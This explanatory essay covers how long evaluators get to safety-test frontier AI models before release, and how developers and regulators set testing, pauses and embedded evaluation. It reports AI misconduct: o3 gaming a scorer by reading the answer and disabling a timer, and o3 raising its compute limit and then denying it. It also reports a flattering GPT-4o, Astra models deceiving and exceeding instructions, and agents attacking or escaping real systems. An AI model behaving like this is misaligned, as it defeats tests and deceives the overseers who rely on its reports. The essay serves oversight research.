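The newspaper's eight sources included OpenAI staff and members of outside testing groups. They said that testers had recently had just days to evaluate new models and that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had six months of testing. The sources blamed competition from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. One current tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

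Testers of GPT-4 found some worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). If so, a test lasting a few days could have missed them. But the testers in 2022 were developing their methods as they went, and a later team that started with those methods might have found the same abilities sooner.

Some of the complaints were about which tests OpenAI ran, not how long testers had. The company had promised to test how dangerous someone could make a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on specialised material, such as material about biological weapons. These tests require custom datasets and outside experts. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini, a small model released shortly before o3, mentions a fine-tuning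 result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

A former technical employee also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints that it went on to change before release, and called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

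The point about automation is partly convincing. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could cover much more than a week in 2022. But automation helps less when somebody has to work out what caused a strange result, and METR had many strange results with o3.

### What METR did in three weeks

METR published its report on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April, the day OpenAI released them. METR said its testing took place "over only three weeks". OpenAI gives the length as 15 days in its system card for the two models. Fifteen working days make three weeks, so the two figures probably describe the same period.

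METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models. OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret METR's own results. METR apparently could not read o3's private reasoning directly, only its final output.

The tests came from two collections METR had built. HCAST contains software tasks that an AI agent has to complete without help, and RE-Bench contains harder problems from AI research, such as making a program run faster. METR summarises the results as a time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures task length by timing skilled people, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

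The time horizon was about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and about 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both models were more capable than any other public model METR had measured, and more capable than it had projected from earlier trends. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

It also caught o3 reward hacking, which means cheating by exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the scoring software for the correct answer it had already calculated, and returned that. The program also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, which made it appear almost infinitely fast.

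OpenAI's system card reports such attempts in roughly 1% of all runs. METR later reported a rate of 0.7% for HCAST and a rate more than 43 times as high for RE-Bench, or about 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the entire scoring program in those tasks.

METR needed human labour to find these cases. Its staff first looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and found cheating in three groups of tasks. They then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced a high score. For HCAST, they had another AI model flag suspicious runs, which they then reviewed by hand. When they tried both methods on runs by an older Claude model, each missed cases that the other found, so METR thinks its count for o3 may be much too low.

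### What more time might have shown

METR published a fuller account of the cheating on 5 June, seven weeks after the launch, including an experiment on whether instructions could stop it. METR ran one task 20 times with each of four added instructions. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the task was described as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

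Businesses planning to let o3 write code unsupervised would have found this useful on launch day. It probably would not have changed the decision to release the model, since METR considered the cheating fairly harmless and easy to spot.

The bigger worry was that METR might have underestimated what o3 could do. Evaluators call the difference between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with better instructions and tools an elicitation gap. Extra weeks help close this gap because testers can improve their setup and try again. METR had faced the same difficulty with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model that it could access for six days in September 2024. It reported then that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

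More days would have helped less with detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can. METR saw no sign of it in o3's output, but the output would not necessarily show it. Detecting it reliably probably requires reading the model's reasoning. In a trial arrangement, METR wrote a program to look for signs of cheating in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR then received 25 of the results to check. According to OpenAI's summary of the o3 report, stronger assurance might also require tests during development as well as on the fully trained model.

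### Testing a version that nobody will use

The former employee's complaint about checkpoints is valid, but it conflicts with the demand for more time. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers who want a month must start with an early checkpoint, and they may have only days if they insist on the final version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this drawback of longer windows in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warning that a model may change so much in 20 working days that the results no longer describe the released version.

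How much it matters that testers saw an early checkpoint depends on what the developer changes afterward. If the developer only adds training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, the checkpoint may look more dangerous than the released version, which is the safer error. If the developer keeps training the model to be more capable, the early results may understate the risk.

METR measured the cheating rates of an earlier version of o3 and later saw similar results with the released one. This supports OpenAI's claim that the versions were close, at least in this behaviour, but it is little evidence of whether they were, for example, equally willing to help with a biological weapon.

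OpenAI also states in the system card that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. But METR's published figures came from the early checkpoints, perhaps because the final versions arrived too late for METR to repeat every test. A sensible compromise would be to run the full set of tests on an early checkpoint and repeat a small selection on the final version. Any large difference would be a reason to postpone the launch and test further.

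Readers of a safety report often can't tell which version of a model the testers had. For example, the American and British governments' testing institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) say their joint evaluation covered "a version of" OpenAI's o1 model.

### How "days" and "weeks" can both be true

OpenAI gave several outside groups access to o3, but its system card states the length of access only for METR, which had weeks. The others could have had days. Apollo Research tested the model for deception. In one test, o3 had a limit of 100 credits of computing time and was told not to change it. It raised the limit to 500, then denied this when a simulated administrator asked. Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges and none of the 4 hard ones. The American and British institutes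 also had early access.

OpenAI's own staff may have had less time than METR. Outside testers can start with an early checkpoint, but the staff who approve the final version have to wait for it. If they got it a few days before launch, they would have been telling the truth when they said their testing lasted days.

The Financial Times's sources may also have had other models in mind. They spoke of recent tests in general, and METR received a GPT-4.5 checkpoint only one week before the model's release in February 2025.

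OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, which fits the newspaper's figure of six months. But the company has not said how long each expert had access. The six months probably cover the whole testing programme, so comparing them with the time one evaluator had with o3 exaggerates the decline.

### Have testing windows become shorter?

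Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have published. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the entries by hand. UK AISI is now called the AI Security Institute, CAISI is the American institute's new name, and SecureBio studies biological risks. A question mark means the point is unconfirmed.

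| Model and launch | Tester and length | Final version tested? | Findings before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts, recruited from about 7 months before | Early versions at first | Some |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers, about 10 weeks before launch | Various checkpoints | Some; testing continued after launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR, 6 days | ? | Testing ended 3 days before |
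| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR, 7 days | No | Published on launch day |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR, 15 days or "three weeks" | No | Published on launch day |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, 3 weeks | ? | Preliminary, 6 days before |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, under a week | No | ? |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR, 2 weeks | ? | Preliminary |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI, 8 days; CAISI, 1 week | ? | Testing by UK AISI ended about 4 days before |
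| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI, 3 working days; CAISI, 1 week | ? | ? |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days | ? | ? |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, ? | Yes | ? |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI, ? | ? | ? |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Outside partner, ?; UK AISI, none | ? | ? |

The earliest testing periods in the table are the longest, but they cover whole programmes with many testers, while the later figures mostly describe single organisations. Following one evaluator at one developer gives a fairer comparison. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's testing period had just become longer when the Financial Times published its report.

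UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models, by contrast, fell from 8 days for Claude Opus 4.5 to 3 working days for Opus 4.6. In September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute tested other Anthropic models in between, and without knowing how long those tests lasted, it's hard to call this a steady trend.

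The published windows are short by European regulators' standard. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The window for GPT-5 comes closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before the launch on 7 August, though its evaluation took only three weeks.

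Developers choose whether to publish how long testers had, so these figures may not be typical. The dates can also overstate the time spent testing, because access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing. Apollo, for example, has indicated that its testing window for Opus 4.6 was shorter than the time between its first access and the launch.

Testing probably also takes more work now. When models can complete tasks that take a person a whole day, evaluators have to build longer tasks, time people on them and give the models longer to run. Unless they have prepared in advance, evaluators may get less done in three weeks in 2026 than they did in the same time for o3.

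### Evidence that short windows do harm

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have time to use existing benchmarks and basic prompting but rarely to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Their argument is plausible, and it would apply to nearly every window in the table. It isn't always true, though, because METR found o3's cheating within three weeks using tests it had already built.

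The clearest documented effect of a short testing schedule is a missing assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. Nobody knows whether Apollo would have found anything serious, but the schedule left the decision-makers with less information.

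Developers can also use time after training to write new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. Staff built these tests only after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have learned to pass them, which makes a good result more convincing. An outside team with a week would struggle to build tests like these.

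Longer testing windows don't solve every problem. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but still couldn't measure it reliably, because the model cheated so often. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the uncertainty range was 13 to 11,400 hours and several of the longest tasks had no data left. Another week of the same tests would have produced more runs with the same fault. METR would have needed time to rebuild the tasks so that the model could not cheat, which it could do between launches.

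OpenAI's best-documented failure from the month of o3's launch was an overly flattering GPT-4o update, which it withdrew after four days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that the model praised some users for stopping their medication. OpenAI admitted that it had no test for flattery before release. Its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but the company went ahead because users who tried the update liked it. This failure did not clearly result from a short testing window either, since OpenAI launched despite a warning and could have done the same after another month of the same tests.

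## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: launches delayed and testing detached from launch

Most outside testers in 2025 worked towards a launch date. OpenAI and Anthropic had both planned in writing to schedule some of their own tests by how much a model had grown or how many months had passed. In the second half of 2026, both companies postponed training, internal use or launches for safety reasons, and both let outside evaluators work inside the company between launches.

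### Tests tied to computing power and the calendar

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for methods that get more out of the same computation. The three-month rule covered improvements made after training, such as better tools for the model.

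Three months later, OpenAI chose a shorter interval in its first Preparedness Framework. It promised to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. If effective compute grows a hundredfold, a fourfold rule leads to three tests, at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting amount, while a twofold rule leads to six.

These rules work a little like an event-driven schedule in a drug trial, because bringing a launch forward doesn't cancel a test. Anthropic had also allowed time for testing. It aimed for models to reach its warning level at about a sixth of the effective compute at which they might become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would just miss the warning level at one test and have four times as much effective compute by the next. Its effective compute could then grow by another half before it reached the danger level, so training could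 continue during testing.

But effective compute predicts a model's abilities only roughly, and the developer does the calculation itself. The rules set when a test was due, but not how many days testers should have or whether outsiders should take part. OpenAI's twofold rule was in force when its staff had about a week for the final tests of GPT-4o.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It thought this and some other procedural lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for a three-day delay. The lapse is still useful evidence about fixed schedules, because nobody could have identified it without a written deadline. In a revised policy published at the same time, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

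OpenAI organised the April 2025 version of its framework around deployments. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some systems that only staff use. By the end of that year, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR had found earlier that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, so developers agreed more on what should trigger extra precautions than on when to check for it.

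Anthropic's original policy also promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. The new version did add a calendar-based duty to publish a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months.

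Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive, because if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the most advanced models may come from less careful companies. But it also makes the timing of a pause depend partly on competitors, who have no duty to consider Anthropic's test results. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway.

### What OpenAI paused in July and August

OpenAI's first halt of the summer concerned a model it had not released. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes the model as able to work for long periods on open-ended problems. OpenAI credits it with work that led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry. Its persistence made it good at mathematics but also gave it more chances to do things that users had not authorised.

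OpenAI noticed the failures, which its existing tests had missed, while a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring. The company stopped access, studied the failures, wrote new tests based on them, and restored limited access in July. Monitored internal use served as a further round of testing that was not tied to a launch date.

On 7 August OpenAI paused activities involving its next major model, Astra. MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) reports that internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the "high" level.

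On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training, along with new security rules. Both followed an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. The company launched Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

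### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. OpenAI's researchers found these problems in internal testing, before the public had access. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. Greater independence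 would have made the faults more serious, because nobody may be watching when such a model exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own. Its leaders presumably made it, though the board's safety committee could also have done so. Jain's explanation covered the test results but not who had acted on them.

Reports describe the decision as a halt, a delay or a cancellation. "Cancellation" fits best because OpenAI confirmed that it would not release this model, and there was no test to pass or date to reach that would end the halt. The company could still train and launch a better-behaved successor, and it would decide for itself whether that model behaved well enough to launch.

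In 2024, OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o allowed it to switch models but keep the launch date. This time the company gave up the launch, which shows that a review before a planned release can stop that release. The case is weaker evidence that such reviews have enough time, because faults this obvious may appear quickly. OpenAI also had less to lose by giving up this launch than it would have had with its first Astra model, which had been on sale for less than a month.

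In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the decision but did not want such decisions left to the company. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called for independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had decided. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying cause in place. This is a reason to run new tests before a successor's launch.

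Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to judge how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI was being unusually cautious or had narrowly avoided a serious mistake.

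### What Anthropic delayed

In August Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By 1 September it had disclosed that it too had paused, halting training of some unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions against real systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had stuck to its initial belief that it was working in a simulation.

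Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Each team's return therefore depended on finishing the work, whatever the date, but Anthropic also wrote the criteria and judged whether teams had met them.

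Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a complete stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers must slow down enough to get through the present stage safely.

Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, so the model did not yet exist. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes a six-week delay to a release. Despite its headline, Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had pushed back training.

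The confusion probably arose because Amodei also announced a separate pause in releases. Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had found that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. The pause had delayed some launches.

A third delay concerned internal deployment. Anthropic had limited its staff's use of one frontier model, which Amodei did not name in this passage, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Unlike a delayed launch, this kind of delay also applies while only the developer's own staff are using a model.

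The fourth measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic had recently said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet its own threshold for concern.

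### What the extra weeks are for

The six-week delay gives Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

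It makes sense to do this work before pretraining, because thieves could steal a partly trained model, and alignment problems may be easier to prevent than to correct. But the delay does not add time for testing the finished model. Unless Anthropic also moves the launch date, it could recover the six weeks by shortening its tests.

Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to break encryption with AI, though Nolan reports that some experts thought the claims overblown. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Amodei's explanation may still be accurate, since a research finding is not a breach of the company's own systems.

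Fourteen days is about ten working days, which is half the European standard for most model evaluations and probably too short for evaluators to design new tests. Amodei said the period may grow. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

The rule restricts only research on future models' capabilities, so employees could presumably use the new model for other work on its first day. A model inclined to take unauthorised actions could do so while writing ordinary software. The separate limit on internal deployment addresses that risk more directly, but Amodei described it as something Anthropic had done for one model.

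### Why testing the final checkpoint can be too late

More time before launch would probably have helped Apollo Research assess Claude Opus 4.6. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no amount of time with a finished model would be enough.

The first reason is that some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, often long before release. A misaligned model might secretly run copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. If outside testers first see the model just before launch, this may already have happened. Giving them two months instead of two weeks would delay the launch, but it wouldn't let them observe what the model did earlier.

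Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development than a final check would. CyberScoop reports that models from several companies, including Google and Meta, also escaped internal test environments during the summer, in some cases hacking real systems while pursuing a task. These models could affect people outside the companies even without public access.

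The second reason is that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as on the model, so two developers with identical models could have very different chances of noticing an attack. Testers with access only to a checkpoint cannot find out whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, or what staff do when they see something suspicious.

Apollo also points to evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, and repeating the same test for another month could make the misleading result look more reliable. Evaluators who can study training and real internal use have more ways to check whether the good behaviour is typical.

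Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But OpenAI's experience in July independently supports the argument, since monitored internal use revealed failures that the company's own tests had missed. Final tests are a poor way to find out what happened during development, but they are still the best way to examine the finished product. They remain necessary because developers often add safeguards late, and somebody has to check whether the version the public will use refuses dangerous requests.

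### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. By the end of November, Anthropic had embedded METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will examine four questions:

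- whether training rewards such behaviour
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens during internal deployment
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

Four months is about ten times as long as Apollo had between its first access to Opus 4.6 and that model's launch. The period also isn't tied to a particular release, so Apollo can follow a problem from one checkpoint to the next. This is closer to the work of a trial's monitoring committee, which can protect participants only if it sees the data while the trial is still running.

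However, Apollo describes the access as "scoped", meaning that the two organisations have set rules limiting what the evaluators may see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners and notes that nobody forced the company to invite them. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate agreement, and Mowshowitz thinks this may well be true.

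Apollo did get the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses access to something important, Apollo can tell readers that its conclusions do not cover it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, which shows why this right is valuable. The right does not let Apollo delay a launch, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to present a restricted study as a full one.

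More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. They also say no evaluator should accept payment that depends on its findings, or have other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture may have trouble meeting the last condition, because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

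Even a fully independent evaluator could find a serious problem without changing what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators lack resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This would at least show when a company proceeds after an evaluator has disproved one of its claims.

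### Who can start, extend or end each measure

| Measure | Who starts it | Who can extend it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests tied to compute or months | The written rule, once the developer finds the interval has passed | The developer | The developer finishes the tests, or rewrites the rule |
| OpenAI's cancelled launch | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nothing for this model; OpenAI can launch a successor |
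| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic decides its classifiers are good enough |
| Limits on one model's internal use | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic is satisfied with its tests and controls |
| Later start of pretraining | Anthropic | Anthropic | January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Wait before capabilities research | The end of training, for a model Anthropic thinks advances the frontier | Anthropic | 14 days |
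| Apollo's work inside OpenAI | Both, by agreement | Both, by a new agreement | Four months |

The developer alone decides the timing in most of these cases. The 14-day wait comes closest to a fixed rule, because it starts and ends without a new decision each time. But Anthropic judges which models advance the frontier, and it can change the wait, which it began as a voluntary experiment. Apollo's pilot is the only measure whose length an outsider helps set, and Apollo cannot extend it without OpenAI's consent.

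A developer can also pause the testing itself. When Anthropic disclosed its models' attacks on real systems, it stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on unreleased models. Gizmodo reports that the company gave no end date, although it had already restarted its own internal tests with new protections. Anthropic had a good reason to pause the tests, because they could cause harm if a model escaped. But for a time, only Anthropic's own staff were testing these models for hacking ability before release.

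Clinical trials sometimes face the same conflict. If a trial procedure is hurting patients, the sponsor may have to suspend it immediately, even though this also stops data collection. The monitoring committee can still study the results it already has. An outside AI tester usually has no comparable right to the company's internal records, which is one reason to embed evaluators there before an emergency.

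### What the delays cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay halves the lead. Anthropic also gave up some work on new models by reassigning employees. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

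Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost, and investors may have been reacting to other news. Anthropic's existing models also remained available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so customers lost nothing immediately. The pause in general releases is a more direct sacrifice because it holds back models that Anthropic could otherwise sell.

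Some critics think the company is still moving much too fast. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

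Amodei defends being at the frontier by arguing that a careful company there can show that responsible practices are possible, and that competition for staff and customers then pushes rivals to copy them. The spread of embedded evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI fits this account. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the acceleration outweighs the benefit, because the safety practices that rivals copy are badly inadequate.

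A voluntary delay also does more commercial harm if competitors don't join it. The day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities. If rivals gain ground this way while Anthropic waits, its leaders will have a stronger commercial reason in January to decide that they have made enough progress on safety.

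## Government access before release: Europe, the United States and Britain

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own delays in 2026. Governments have begun to write rules about timing too, but their demands differ widely. The European Union expects developers to give testers about four weeks. The United States asks for access to some models up to 30 days before a limited release, which is a maximum, not a minimum. Britain's government testing institute relies on developers to give it access, and California wants regular reports whether or not a model is about to launch.

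### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning their most advanced abilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

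Signatories have to name in advance the trigger points at which they will run extra tests. They can define these by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access to the model. A developer might choose every doubling of computing power and the first day of internal use. The tests can be quick and automated. If one shows that the model is unexpectedly good at hacking, the developer may need to investigate more widely or carry out a full risk assessment.

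This resembles the testing intervals that Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves in 2023, but the code doesn't specify one. Each developer picks its trigger points and justifies them in a safety framework, which it must finish within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. By then the developer may already have seen some test results, whereas a trial's committee ideally agrees on its charter before the first patient joins.

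The developer must complete a full assessment before release, whatever happened at the trigger points. Under the code, both the developer's own testers and independent outside evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. The code treats "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods, though most published testing windows have been shorter.

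However, the 20 days are only an example of adequate time. The FDA's two months of safety follow-up for COVID-19 vaccines was much firmer, because no efficacy result could shorten it. An AI developer can argue that a familiar test needs less than 20 days, and will sometimes be right. It can also do without outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

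Under the code, signatories should finish the full assessment before launching a model, and may release it only after determining that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, they must withhold or restrict the model, add protections and assess it again. The developer makes this judgement, and the code does not require a regulator to approve the launch.

The developer must send a full report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by launch day. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the developer has sent an interim report and the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the launch but can leave out much of the detail about the tests. The office could therefore have the developer's conclusion without all the evidence behind it for up to three weeks while people are already using the model.

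After launch, the developer must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, or sooner if something undermines its safety case, such as a serious incident or a better method of testing. It must also finish a new assessment before releasing any change to the model that would undermine the safety case. Launches still affect this schedule, because the six-month update is not due if a more capable model will come out in less than a month.

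The full report also has to describe the access and resources that testers received, presumably including how much time they had. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore know the length of every testing window, while everyone else depends on what developers choose to disclose.

### Who has to follow the European rules

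The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. If they offer models with systemic risk in Europe, they must still comply with the Act, but they can try to show compliance in another way, so the 20 days are at most a benchmark for them.

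The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission then had to wait a year before it could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to RANE's *Brussels to gain enforcement powers over most capable AI models* (2026).

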